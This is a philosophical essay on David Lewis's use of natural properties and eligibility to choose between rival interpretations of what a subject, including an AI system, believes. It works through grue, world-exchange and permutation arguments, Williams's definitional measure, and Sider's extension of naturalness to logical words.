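# Naturalness and eligibility as tie-breakers between interpretations of AI systems

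## Why does the evidence leave several interpretations standing?

To attribute a belief to someone is to describe them as taking the world to be a certain way. People often do this to one another, as when they see someone pick up an umbrella and conclude that she thinks it will rain. They do it to machines too, as when a researcher says that a language model (a program that learns from text to produce more text) believes Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers have long suspected that the facts may not settle which such descriptions are right. Two descriptions can differ about what a subject believes and still fit everything the subject does or would do.

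The philosopher David Lewis thought that the contents of the beliefs could partly solve this problem. Some properties mark real similarities between things, and Lewis called these *natural*. He held that, other things equal, an interpretation is better if the properties it uses are more natural. Ted Sider, Brian Weatherson and J. Robert G. Williams have since developed, reinterpreted or revised the idea. Whether it could help decide what an AI system believes depends on which problem Lewis wanted it to solve.

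### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined getting to know a man called Karl from scratch. The interpreter begins with no idea what Karl believes, wants or means by his words, but knows everything about him as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the charge of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what would have happened to him if things had gone differently. The interpreter must use these facts to "solve for the rest", namely Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in both the interpreter's language and Karl's, and the meanings of Karl's sentences.

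Nobody could carry this out, but that did not matter for Lewis's purposes. He used the all-knowing interpreter to ask how far, and by what constraints, the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes. Lewis assumed that no further facts could settle what the physical facts leave open, so two Karls who matched in every physical respect could not differ in a belief.

Other versions of the problem start from other data. Donald Davidson, who named the programme in 1973, let his interpreter use only Karl's behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds a computational version for AI. For a neural network, the interpreter gets the structure, the weights (the numbers that training sets), the activations (the values that a particular input produces), the inputs and outputs, the history, and relevant facts about the environment. The interpreter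 must work out from these what the system believes and wants. Lewis's version could not be carried out because nobody has the full facts about a brain. Chalmers points out that the task is more realistic with an AI system, since people can know the computation almost completely and can find out what the system would do under other conditions. When two interpretations of a person both seem to work, one can always suppose that some hidden fact about the brain would decide between them. This is harder to suppose about a neural network, which anyone with access to the weights can copy and run repeatedly.

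According to interpretationism, solving Lewis's problem amounts to saying what belief is, because a system believes whatever the best overall interpretation of it ascribes to it. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, attributes to Davidson and Daniel Dennett the bold conjecture that our best judgements of a subject's beliefs cannot diverge from the truth about them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a version that applies to machines, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. The main rival is representationalism, on which having beliefs requires inner states with the right content and causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, for an interpretationist, inner states of a particular kind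 are not directly relevant.

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott argues that Lewis was never an interpretationist in Davidson's sense, because he took beliefs to be real inner states that cause behaviour and identified them by the role such states typically play in creatures of the subject's kind. In a 1983 postscript, Lewis called his own statement of the Karl problem "unduly individualistic". It is unclear whether a language model's kind would be its exact copies, its product family, or everything with the same architecture. But on either reading of Lewis, some set of constraints has to match contents to states, and the problem described next lies in those constraints.

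Some people deny that language models have beliefs. On the view Lederman and Mahowald call bibliotechnism, a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, that passes on what people have written. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that there is no consensus on the question. Anyone who finds "belief" too strong a word for a machine can substitute Chalmers's generalized propositional attitudes, which include even a thermostat's registering of 60 degrees. The problem of choosing between interpretations will be much the same.

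### Fit, charity and ties

*Fit* is the match between an interpretation and the system's evidence, behaviour and other given data. Lewis returned to the problem in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), which gives some examples. A state that counts as an intention to raise a hand should normally make the hand rise, and a state that normally arises when something round is in view is a plausible candidate for the experience of seeing something round. Fit also covers what a system would do in situations that never arise. In Elliott's example, Karl is afraid of clowns and would run if the circus came to town. An interpretation that leaves out this fear is wrong about him even if the circus never comes. Testers can often observe such behaviour in an AI system by running it on an input it would never otherwise have received.

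*Charity* is the principle that, other things equal, an interpretation should make the subject reasonable. Lewis proposed in 1974 that there should be a common method of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from the evidence of his subject, Karl, to roughly Karl's beliefs. This is more forgiving than a crude version in which the interpreter attributes her own opinions wherever she can, and it sometimes requires attributing mistakes. If a model's training text stops before an election that the incumbent loses, the charitable interpretation is that the model believes the incumbent is still in office.

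A *tie* is a case in which two interpretations disagree about content but fit all possible data equally well, so no test could decide between them. A shortage of data can look like a tie. For example, researchers train small classifiers called probes to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. Friedman and Duede worry that a probe for truth might be picking up something else that mostly goes along with truth in the labelled examples, such as being common knowledge among ordinary people. That is a serious problem for the researcher, but it need not be a tie, because a batch of popular falsehoods would help to distinguish truth from common knowledge.

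In 1974 Lewis conceded that interpretation leaves some looseness. The truth conditions of whole sentences do not fix how to parse them or what each word contributes. And where no interpretation satisfies every constraint, several compromises may be equally good, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he would not accept that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about the subject's beliefs. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, they would have proved that we had not yet found all the constraints. He labelled the remark "Credo" and gave no argument for it. In 1983 he himself proved that fit, taken as the only constraint, does allow such disagreement.

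### Green and grue

The standard illustration is a puzzle about induction that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. A thing is *grue* if it is green and somebody observes it, or if it is blue and nobody ever does. Every emerald that anyone has seen is green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence that seems to support "all emeralds are green" fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well, even though the two generalisations conflict about every emerald that nobody will ever see. Goodman asked why it is reasonable to extend one pattern to new cases and not the other.

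Interpreters face the same puzzle. Suppose a subject has seen many emeralds, all green, and now says "All emeralds are green." She may believe that they are green, or she may believe that they are grue and use the word "green" to mean grue. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson uses a grue that differs from green only among objects that neither the subject nor anyone she talks to could possibly be acquainted with. We therefore can't test her with a stone that is only one of the two, because any stone we could show her is either both green and grue or neither.

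### Exchanging worlds

Lewis's argument generalises this. It uses a simplified picture of a subject, built from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An interpretation consists of two functions, C and V. C assigns each world a probability, which represents the subject's opinions before any evidence. V assigns each world a number, which represents how much the subject would like that world to be the real one. When evidence E arrives, the subject discards the worlds that E rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. C and V *rationalise* an act if its expected value, on the updated probabilities, is at least as high as that of any alternative. C and V *fit* the subject if, for every course of evidence it might receive, it would go on to do something they rationalise.

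Now call two worlds equivalent if they are alike in the subject's evidence and in the subject's behaviour. They can differ as much as you like in everything else. Let f be a rule that exchanges equivalent worlds in pairs, perhaps leaving some worlds where they are, and for any set of worlds S let f(S) be the set of worlds that f puts in their place. Weatherson states the new interpretation like this:

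C′(f(S)) = C(S)  and  V′(f(S)) = V(S)

Each world hands over its probability and its value, together, to its partner. To see that fit survives, take the set A of worlds where the subject performs some act, and the set E of worlds where it has some evidence. Partners are alike in evidence and behaviour, so each of these sets contains both members of a pair or neither, and f maps each set onto itself. The expected value of the act given the evidence is

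Σ C(w)V(w) ÷ C(A and E), with the sum running over every world w in both A and E.

Replacing C and V with C′ and V′ only reorders the terms of the sum and leaves the divisor unchanged. Every act therefore keeps its expected value after every course of evidence, so C′ and V′ rationalise exactly the same behaviour as C and V.

Requiring consistency does not rule out C′ either. An exchange of worlds preserves all logical relations between propositions, so if S entails T, then f(S) entails f(T). C′ therefore obeys the probability axioms whenever C does, and it changes with evidence by the same rule. Both interpretations will satisfy any constraint that refers only to logic, probability, evidence and behaviour.

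### A purchasing agent

Suppose a jeweller uses an AI agent to buy stock. A seller offers a sealed crate of emeralds, which will go straight to a bank vault as an investment. Every emerald in the agent's records was green. Whether the agent buys the crate or passes, it will never receive any information about the colour of these stones. Because its behaviour differs, worlds where it buys are not equivalent to worlds where it passes. Each act therefore needs its own pair of worlds, one with green stones and one with blue.

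| World | C | V | C′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys, stones green | 0.45 | 10 | 0.05 | −20 |
| Agent buys, stones blue | 0.05 | −20 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Agent passes, stones green | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Agent passes, stones blue | 0.05 | 10 | 0.45 | 0 |

On C and V, buying is worth (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × −20) ÷ 0.5 = 7 and passing is worth (0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 10) ÷ 0.5 = 1, so the agent should buy. On C′ and V′, buying is worth (0.05 × −20 + 0.45 × 10) ÷ 0.5 = 7 and passing is worth (0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 1, so the agent should again buy, by the same margin. But C and V describe an agent that is 90% confident the stones are green and wants green stones, while C′ and V′ describe one that is 90% confident they are blue and wants blue stones. Both interpretations lead to the same choice because the odd belief and the odd desire cancel out.

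Asking the agent does not settle which interpretation is right. If it answers "green", the answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the interpreter cannot assume in advance what the word means. In the order Lewis favoured, the interpreter first finds beliefs and desires that rationalise all the agent's behaviour, including its speech, and then works out what its words mean. Answering "green" and answering "blue" are therefore two more acts, each with its own pairs of worlds to exchange, and the same arithmetic applies.

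In worlds where someone opens the crate in front of the agent's camera, the stones' colour is part of the agent's evidence. A world with green stones then has no blue partner, so the exchange leaves it unchanged, and on both interpretations the agent expects to see green. The rival interpretation is strange because it describes an agent that expects the stones to be green if it sees them and blue if it doesn't. In other words, the agent expects them to be grue.

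Other changes besides exchanges also preserve fit because, as Lewis noted, fit depends only on the total probability of each class of equivalent worlds and the expected value within it. We can therefore give all four worlds a probability of 0.25, and set the value at 7 in both worlds where the agent buys and at 1 in both where it passes. On this interpretation, the agent has no view about the colour of unseen stones and does not care about it. It still buys, because the expected values of buying and passing are still 7 and 1. This interpretation is much less outlandish than the grue one, and might even be true of a buying program, so we can't dismiss ties as contests between a sensible interpretation and an absurd one.

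This may not all carry over to real systems. Lewis called his simplifications "dire". He left out intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of a subject's logical ability, among other things, and could only conjecture that including them would make no difference. It is also unclear whether language models have anything as stable as V. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive of beliefs and desires but not decisive. Still, Lewis's conjecture looks sound to the extent that a richer theory just adds more relations among evidence, inner states and behaviour, because the purchasing agent's weights, activations and outputs are the same whichever row of the table gets the 0.45. Knowing more about the agent's internal workings would break the tie only if we also had a principle that connects those workings to one content rather than another.

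### Is belief relative to the interpreter?

Suppose two people interpret the purchasing agent, and both know its weights, its activations on every input and everything it would do in any situation. One concludes that it believes the unseen stones are green, the other that it believes they are blue. Neither has made a false prediction or overlooked a measurement. If interpretationism is true, the agent believes whatever the best interpretation ascribes to it, so there is no belief independent of the interpretations that one person has detected and the other has missed. And if each interpretation is best by its owner's standards, the agent seems to believe one thing relative to one interpreter and something else relative to the other.

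On Elliott's reading of the 1974 paper, when two interpretations tie for best overall, it is indeterminate which is true, and an interpreter who insists on either goes beyond the facts. On the relativist picture, two interpreters who choose differently are both right, which would be a stranger result than indeterminacy.

The choice of interpretation affects both how accurate the agent's beliefs are and what goals it has. If the stones in the vault are green, the agent is nearly right about them on one interpretation and badly wrong on the other. Elliott explains that Lewis thought of contents as labels for keeping track of inner states, much as numbers keep track of temperatures. Water at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 Fahrenheit, but switching scales never makes an accurate thermometer faulty, whereas switching interpretations can make an accurate belief false. Chalmers wants to attribute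 beliefs and goals to AI partly for safety, to find out what a system is aiming at and what it takes the world to be like. An answer that changed with the auditor would be of little use for that.

Charity rules out the grue-minded agent only by the interpreter's own standard of what is reasonable. By our standard, no reasonable buyer thinks that a stone's colour depends on whether the buyer gets to look at it. Lewis acknowledged in 1974 that the standard was our own. To the objection that this is only our opinion, he replied by asking whether we had better go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a good reply, but it doesn't remove the relativism. An interpreter who expected unseen emeralds to be blue could say the same, and by her standard the charitable reading of the agent is the one on which it agrees with her. She would be wrong only if something favoured green over grue regardless of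 what anyone thinks. By 1983 Lewis believed he had found this in an objective difference between the properties themselves, which makes some contents more eligible than others for a subject to believe.

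## How does Lewis use natural properties to choose between interpretations?

On the standard reading of *New Work for a Theory of Universals* and the later *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis held that the correct interpretation is the one with the best total score. An interpretation gains points for fitting the data and loses points for assigning unnatural contents. Some scholars doubt that Lewis held this view, but most of the later debate is about it.

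### The natural minority

Lewis counted any class of things as a property, so there is a property that belongs only to the Moon, Napoleon and your left shoe. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing one is no evidence that they are alike. Likeness depends on a small minority, the natural properties, which also give things their causal powers. The perfectly natural properties are the most select of these, and are roughly just enough to describe the world completely without redundancy.

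Lewis expected physics to identify the natural properties, and suggested mass, charge and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks. He pointed out that when physicists found that neutrinos are not all alike, they found that some natural property divides them, rather than that different neutrinos belong to different classes, which anybody could have said in advance.

Lewis left open what makes a property natural. Perhaps the things that have it literally share a constituent, as in D. M. Armstrong's theory of universals, or perhaps naturalness is a basic fact with no further explanation. But he insisted that properties don't become natural by being common objects of thought. If they did, we would have to work out what people think about before we knew which properties were natural, and Lewis believed that nobody could do this while treating all properties alike.

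### Measuring naturalness by definitions

Few of the things people think about are perfectly natural. We had words for sticks, cats and stars long before anyone had a word for quark flavour. Lewis therefore needed degrees of naturalness, and in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) he proposed that "chains of definability" connect the less natural properties to the perfectly natural ones. The chains are long for cats, pencils and puddles, and far longer for utterly miscellaneous classes.

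Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, turns this into a measure. He starts with a canonical language, which has a predicate for each perfectly natural property and some logical equipment, such as "and", "not", "every" and "is identical to". A formula of this language defines a property P if, necessarily, a thing has P exactly when the formula is true of it. Then

d(P) = the length of the shortest formula that defines P,

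and the lower the number, the more natural the property. One simple way to measure length is to count connectives. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each scores 0, and the property of having both scores 1.

For a harder comparison, Lewis used an example from Saul Kripke. *Quaddition* is just like addition for smaller numbers, but gives the answer 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds some enormous bound. Somebody who has never dealt with numbers that large has done nothing to show that she adds rather than quadds. Let S mean that both numbers are within the bound, A that z is their sum, and F that z is 5. Then z is the result of quadding if

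(S and A) or (not-S and F).

With only "and" and "not" available, this becomes

not(not(S and A) and not(not-S and F)).

Defining quaddition this way takes seven connectives on top of the whole definition of addition, plus whatever is needed to define the bound and the number 5. Unless quaddition has a shorter definition, addition is the more natural operation. Lewis concluded that a person doing ordinary sums intends to add, even if nothing about her brain or behaviour favours adding over quadding. She could intend to quadd, but she would have to do something unusual, such as resolve to start quadding tomorrow to tease philosophers.

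Nobody has written out a definition of "cat" in the language of physics, and Williams admits to having no real idea what such a definition of shoes or string would look like. We can still use the measure to compare pairs like adding and quadding. The obvious definition of quadding contains a definition of adding, so we can tell that it is longer without knowing the length of either.

Objects, like properties, differ in how eligible they are to be referred to. Lewis's cat Bruce is a better candidate for reference than the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical composition change abruptly at Bruce's boundary, but not at the chunk's.

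To grade a whole interpretation, Williams proposes adding up the lengths for everything it assigns to the subject's words:

total length = d(P₁) + d(P₂) + … + d(Pₙ),

where P₁ is what the first word stands for, and so on. The lower the total, the more eligible the interpretation. Adding like this requires actual numbers, and a mere ranking of properties would not be enough. Williams imagines a language with three predicates, "rock", "tree" and "human", and three interpretations of it:

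| Word | Most natural | Next | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A | B | C |
| "tree" | B | C | A |
| "human" | C | A | B |

Interpretation A does better than B on two words out of three, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so the word-by-word rankings form a cycle. Ranking interpretations by their total scores cannot produce a cycle. Anyone who treats "more natural than" as basic, without definitions, needs some other way to get from ranking properties to ranking whole interpretations.

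### Weighing eligibility against fit

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis held that fit and eligibility are both matters of degree and trade off, so that the correct interpretations "strike the best balance" between them. This gives eligibility a larger role than a pure tie-breaker, which would matter only when two interpretations fit equally well.

The two rules can lead to different interpretations. Suppose a community has applied the word "gold" to 100 samples, of which 94 are gold and six are pyrite. The word could mean the element, or it could mean either the element or pyrite. Score each interpretation by the number of samples it gets right, minus the length of its definition multiplied by some weight.

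| What "gold" means | Samples right | Definition length | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The element | 94 | 20 | 84 | 92 |
| The element or pyrite | 100 | 45 | 77.5 | 95.5 |

If eligibility only breaks ties, the second interpretation wins by 100 to 94 on fit, and the definitions never matter. If eligibility is weighted against fit, the first interpretation wins at any weight above 0.24. At 0.5, for example, it wins and the community has made six mistakes, while at 0.1 the second interpretation still wins. If all 100 samples had been gold, the two interpretations would have tied on fit and the first, the element, would have won at any weight above zero, so breaking ties is a special case of Lewis's rule.

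Lewis needed to balance eligibility against fit. If only eligibility mattered, our ancestors' words for sticks and cats would have referred to fundamental physical properties. If eligibility only broke ties, and fit simply meant making people's statements true, every mistake about gold would be a reason to think that "gold" meant something more complicated. Lewis never said how much weight eligibility should have. He accepted that the trade-off is vague and that some reference is moderately indeterminate as a result.

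A less crude measure of fit would include speakers' informed judgements. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, observes that speakers who know the facts about gold and pyrite judge that "gold" refers only to the element. On this measure, the element already fits better without help from naturalness. Chalmers then asks whether naturalness could ever override such judgements. If it could, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, an example he credits to John Hawthorne, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Lewis could reply that eligibility does not weigh enough for that, but he gave no independent way of setting the weight, so he would seem to be choosing it to get the right answer.

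This dispute doesn't affect ties like the one over the purchasing agent and the unseen emeralds, because giving naturalness any positive weight has the same result as using it as a tie-breaker.

### Billy and the Taj Mahal

Hilary Putnam's argument resembles the exchange of worlds, but with objects exchanged instead. Putnam argued against the idea that our words refer to whatever would make our overall theory of the world true, because far too many assignments of reference would do so. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2005) gives a simple version involving a person called Billy.

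Let the *image* of Billy be the Taj Mahal, let the image of the Taj Mahal be Billy, and let everything else be its own image. The permuted interpretation makes each name refer to the image of its usual referent, so "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal. The predicates change to match, so "runs" applies to a thing if and only if that thing's image runs.

On the permuted interpretation of "Billy runs", "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal, and "runs" applies to an object exactly when that object's image runs. The image of the Taj Mahal is Billy, so the sentence is true exactly when Billy runs, just as on the ordinary interpretation. The same reasoning works for any permutation φ of objects. A name that normally refers to a now refers to φ(a), and a predicate now applies to φ(a) exactly when it normally applies to a. Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, and so do the complex sentences built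 from them. Further versions of the argument also preserve truth conditions.

Lewis's measure counts against the permuted interpretation because of what has happened to the predicates. The new meaning of "runs", written out in full, is something like this:

x is neither Billy nor the Taj Mahal, and x runs; or x is the Taj Mahal, and Billy runs; or x is Billy, and the Taj Mahal runs.

The ordinary meaning needs only a definition of running, while the new one also needs a way of singling out Billy and the Taj Mahal in fundamental terms. Swapping the names' referents adds no complexity overall, but many predicates need the same sort of addition. As Williams explains, such an interpretation is parasitic on the sensible one, because it has all of the sensible one's complexity and more.

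This normally happens, but it isn't guaranteed. The measure uses the shortest definition of each content, and an interpretation described in a roundabout way might also have a short definition that nobody has noticed. Williams exploits this possibility with an arithmetical interpretation, which is much harder to rule out than the one about Billy.

Putnam objected that any constraint his opponents propose is just another sentence added to their theory. If they say that words refer to natural properties, a permuted interpretation can make that sentence true too by giving "natural" a suitable new meaning. Lewis replied that this confuses satisfying a description of the constraint with obeying the constraint. An interpretation has to assign properties that really are natural. One that assigns a gerrymandered class to "runs" doesn't do this, even if it also makes the sentence "running is natural"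 true.

The reply seems correct to me, but it has two drawbacks. The first is that we don't entirely control what we refer to, because the constraint doesn't come from any decision of ours. The second is metaphysical, since Lewis has to hold that classes are real and that they divide into the arbitrary and the natural. Bas van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, labels this position "anti-nominalism", and Putnam called such talk "medieval-sounding". Lewis saw nothing wrong with sounding medieval, and argued that anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts the division, because physicists claim to discover which properties are special.

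### The link with laws of nature

Williams argues that the constraint follows from something Lewis already believed about laws of nature. If Williams is right, Lewis had a reason to adopt it besides wanting to rule out unwelcome interpretations.

Lewis held that the laws of nature are the regularities in the system of truths about the world that best combines simplicity with information. Williams asks us to imagine two theories of microphysics that are identical except that the second contains an extra law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light, which no atom ever does. All the facts about where particles are and what they do are therefore consistent with both theories. If laws depend only on such facts, fit alone can't decide whether the extra law holds, but simplicity can, because the extra law adds an axiom without adding information about any actual particle.

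However, simplicity depends on vocabulary. In *New Work*, Lewis takes an arbitrary theory and introduces a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where that theory is true. The single axiom "everything is F" then conveys as much as the whole theory. If this were allowed, a one-line theory could imply every truth, and every regularity would count as a law. Lewis therefore compares theories only after writing their axioms in terms of perfectly natural properties. F would then need a long definition, so the axiom would no longer be simpler than the original theory.

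We can treat an interpretation of a language as a theory too. Its data are the truth conditions of sentences, and its axioms say things like "the word 'atom' applies to something if and only if it is an atom". Suppose we rewrite every axiom in the canonical language. The axiom for each word has a fixed part, of length k, and a definition of whatever the word stands for. For n words,

length of the theory = nk + d(P₁) + d(P₂) + … + d(Pₙ).

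The term nk is the same for every interpretation of the same n words, so the simplest theory is also the most eligible interpretation. Eligibility is therefore simplicity, measured as Lewis had already measured it for physics, and preferring natural contents is one case of preferring simple theories.

Williams finds support for this in Lewis's earlier work. In 1975, before he adopted natural properties, Lewis said that the correct grammar for a population's language is the best one, and worried that this was no more objective than our notion of "best". On Williams's account, Lewis later kept this condition and gave it an objective standard of simplicity, rather than adding a new condition. This also explains why linguists can discover meanings by looking for the simplest theory that fits the data, since an interpretation is correct because it is the best such theory.

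That is a good answer to the charge that the constraint is ad hoc, but only for people who share Lewis's view of laws and, like him, need perfectly natural properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* develops versions of his accounts of laws, counterfactuals and reference that don't use such properties. If those versions succeed, eligibility loses the independent support that Williams found for it.

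The derivation leaves open why the mass and charge of particles should affect what the ancient Romans meant by their words, when no Roman knew anything about fundamental physics. Williams (2010) raises this question in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*. He imagines Crazy Cate, who scores interpretations just as Lewis does but writes her definitions in a language whose basic predicates stand for the permuted images of natural properties. One response is that Lewis's theory needs no deeper explanation if it gives the right results about reference and Cate's does not. Williams is sympathetic to both sides, and suggests that the choice between the two languages may ultimately be conventional, although one convention may be objectively the best.

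### What did Newton mean by "mass"?

Philosophers call the tendency Lewis described *reference magnetism*. When usage does not decide what a word or thought is about, it is about certain properties rather than others. In a standard example from physics, relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from its relativistic mass, which increases with its speed. The two are almost equal at everyday speeds, so Newton had no reason to separate them. He thought that mass was unaffected by motion, which is true only of rest mass, and that momentum was mass times velocity, which is exactly true only of relativistic mass. Hartry Field concluded in 1973 that the old use of "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity.

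Williams describes how reference magnetism could produce a different verdict. Physicists now generally use "mass" for rest mass, which they regard as more interesting because it does not depend on a frame of reference. We are inclined to say that Newton was also talking about rest mass and was wrong about some of its features. If his usage did not favor either candidate, the greater naturalness of rest mass could have settled what he was referring to. Simultaneity seems similar. People used to think that whether two events are simultaneous does not depend on the observer. It would be odd to interpret them as talking about some complicated relation that makes them right, when we can say that they were wrong about simultaneity.

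I think this is weaker evidence than it first appears. Lewis used Field's example to illustrate moderate indeterminacy, in which a term has two imperfect candidates and refers equally to both. Williams acknowledges that a causal theory of reference could also favour rest mass, if rest mass, but not its rival, stood in the right causal relations to Newton's use of the word. And since we use "mass" for rest mass, it is unsurprising that we find it natural to report Newton's views in those terms.

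Chalmers compares "mass" with "weight". Mass is more natural than weight, so if naturalness affected the reference of all words equally, "weight" would presumably refer to mass, which it doesn't. Chalmers suggests that naturalness matters more for "mass" because speakers' own theory of mass includes the claim that it is a natural quantity. On this account, "mass" refers to something natural for much the same reason that "the tallest spy" refers to someone tall.

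This explanation does not work against Putnam's argument, because a permuted interpretation also changes the meaning of "natural". Chalmers accepts that something outside speakers' theories must fix some references. He would look first at the inferential roles of words and at a small stock of basic concepts. He doubts that naturalness is needed, except perhaps to break ties.

### Natural quantifiers and connectives

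Lewis's measure depends on logical words, which do not stand for physical properties. In *New Work*, Lewis set the issue aside by supposing, for the simplest case, that the interpretation of logical vocabulary "somehow takes care of itself". But the choice of logical words affects the lengths of definitions. Quaddition needed seven extra connectives in a language with "and" and "not". It needs four if "or" is also available, and only one if the language has a single connective meaning "if S then A, otherwise F". Without some limit on the connectives, we could shorten the definition of almost anything by inventing a connective for the purpose.

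Sider's solution is to let logical words be natural or unnatural too. In *Writing the Book of the World*, he imagines a universe full of fluid, red in one half and blue in the other. Its observers ignore the boundary between the colours, divide the universe along a diagonal, and call the two regions "bred" and "rue". Sider thinks that even if everything they say is true, they miss the world's *structure*, because their concepts do not match the way the world is divided. Structure is his term for Lewis's naturalness extended from predicates to every kind of expression.

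A quantifier is a word such as "everything" or "there is", and Sider's example of a bad one is "schmexists". There schmexists an F if some predicate in some sentence of his book expresses the property of being an F. He thinks "schmexists" is to "exists" as "grue" is to "green". In his ideal language, Ontologese, every word matches some structure in the world, so logical words have to meet the same standard as "mass" and "charge".

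One of Sider's reasons, in *Beyond the Predicate*, is that philosophers already disagree about such words. Disputes about what exists center on quantifiers, disputes about time on tenses, and disputes about intuitionist logic on connectives. We can ask the same questions about the standing of these expressions as we can about the standing of a predicate. Sider suggests that we could learn the answers from successful theories, because a theory's success is evidence for its basic concepts as well as for the objects it mentions. Some logical concepts have been so successful that we forget we chose them.

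In *Ontological Realism*, Sider (2009) also argues from reference. Other meanings for my word "everything" would fit all my past sentences but behave bizarrely in new ones, and Sider thinks that only structure can exclude them and make the word a universal quantifier. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud notes that an opponent might appeal instead to what speakers would be disposed to say if they were perfectly rational and able to utter any sentence. He therefore constructs deviant meanings that would fit even those dispositions.

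Sud assumes that our language cannot express every proposition. Suppose p is a proposition it cannot express, and take the condition that a thing meets if and only if p is true. None of our predicates expresses this condition. A deviant interpretation of "there is" could then work normally with every other condition, but yield the proposition that monkeys fly when combined with this one. No sentence in the language combines "there is" with this condition, so every sentence keeps its usual truth conditions. The names and predicates also keep their usual meanings, so the naturalness of predicates can't favour the normal interpretation of "there is" over the deviant one.

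Sud's second construction changes what a predicate stands for. It starts with a word, such as "unicorn", that is assumed to apply to nothing in any possible world. Sud reassigns the word to a perfectly natural property that nothing in the actual world has, and reinterprets the logical words so that every sentence still means what it did before. "Unicorn" now stands for something at least as natural as it used to. If only what predicates stand for can be natural, this interpretation may even rank above the correct one. Sud admits that his assumptions are controversial, but thinks it would be bizarre if determinate reference depended on them. His results show that reference magnetism needs natural logical words, which is a reason either to accept such words or to give up reference magnetism.

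Some of the resistance to Sider's applying naturalness to words like "not" and "there is" comes from how Lewis introduced the notion. Natural properties make things similar, but everything exists, so existing hardly seems to make things similar. There is also no obvious entity for these words to stand for, and so nothing to be natural. Sider replies that Lewis never defined naturalness as similarity, and that we can say a word matches the world's structure without supposing that it names anything. Dorr, in *Reading 'Writing the Book of the World'*, judges Sider's defence of the notion's intelligibility almost entirely successful, apart from some exotic uses.

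Others hold that logical words don't describe the world, because conventions alone make logical truths true. Sider answers that a convention cannot guarantee a word's meaning. We may decide that a word must mean whatever makes certain sentences true, and find that no meaning does so, that several do, or that some other factor overrides our decision.

It is harder to find evidence for one logical vocabulary over another. The success of logic is a reason to have some logical vocabulary, but "and" with "not" can express exactly what "or" with "not" can express. Quine showed how to replace quantifiers and variables with operators that can express the same things. These vocabularies lead to the same predictions, but the length of a definition can depend on which one is used. This may not matter much for the permuted interpretation of "Billy", which is likely to need longer definitions in any of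 them. But when two contents have definitions of nearly the same length, the choice of logical vocabulary could determine which of them a subject believes.

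## Can the most natural interpretation be the wrong one?

Lewis's rule excludes the permuted interpretation of "Billy" because its definitions are longer, since they contain the ordinary ones and add a swap. As Williams points out, a deviant interpretation built in some other way might fit the data and have shorter definitions than the ordinary one. Lewis's rule would then pick the wrong interpretation rather than leave reference undecided.

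If the universe repeated itself at regular intervals, we could take every name to refer to the corresponding object one interval further on, and this interpretation would be as natural as the ordinary one. A follower of Lewis could accept some indeterminacy in that case, and our universe presumably doesn't repeat. Williams therefore looked for an interpretation that fits, is at least as simple as the ordinary one, and is too crazy for anyone to accept.

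### Zero is a dog

Leon Henkin proved in 1949 that every consistent theory in first-order logic (the logic of names, predicates, "and", "not" and "every") has a model. A model assigns things to the theory's words in such a way that every sentence of the theory is true. Williams illustrates the method with a theory whose only non-logical word is "Dog", and which consists of two sentences:

Something is a dog.
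Something is not a dog.

First, we name an example of each thing the theory says exists. We call the dog "Fido" and the other thing "Betsy", and add "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog". Next, we settle every other question that can be asked in this language, such as whether there is a third thing, in any way that avoids contradiction. Then we use the names themselves as the objects, so "Fido" refers to the name "Fido", "Betsy" refers to the name "Betsy", and "dog" applies only to the name "Fido".

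The objects don't have to be names, so we can replace them one for one with anything else. If 0 replaces "Fido" and 1 replaces "Betsy", then "Dog" applies to 0 and to nothing else. On this interpretation, something is a dog, namely 0, and something is not a dog, namely 1, so both of the original sentences are true even though the interpretation includes no animals.

Williams applies the method to a whole language. His target is global descriptivism, which Lewis set out in *Putnam's Paradox* for the sake of argument. On this view, the correct interpretation is one that makes a community's total theory true, which Williams takes to be all the platitudes that people find too obvious to question. He assumes that these platitudes don't require infinitely many things to exist. For some n, we can then add "there are exactly n things" without contradiction, and Henkin's method provides an interpretation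 on which the community is talking about the numbers from 0 to n − 1. "Dog", "table" and "human" each apply to some list of these numbers, and every platitude is true.

### Adding layers to physics

The definitions in the arithmetical interpretation have a fixed total length. Each predicate applies to at most n numbers, so we could define it by listing them, and there are only finitely many predicates. Let m be the total number of connectives in these definitions. This number is enormous, but it depends only on the platitudes and on n, so it would be the same whatever tables and dogs were made of. Williams has to assume that the words for numbers are perfectly natural, or at least that they have finite definitions that don't vary from world to world.

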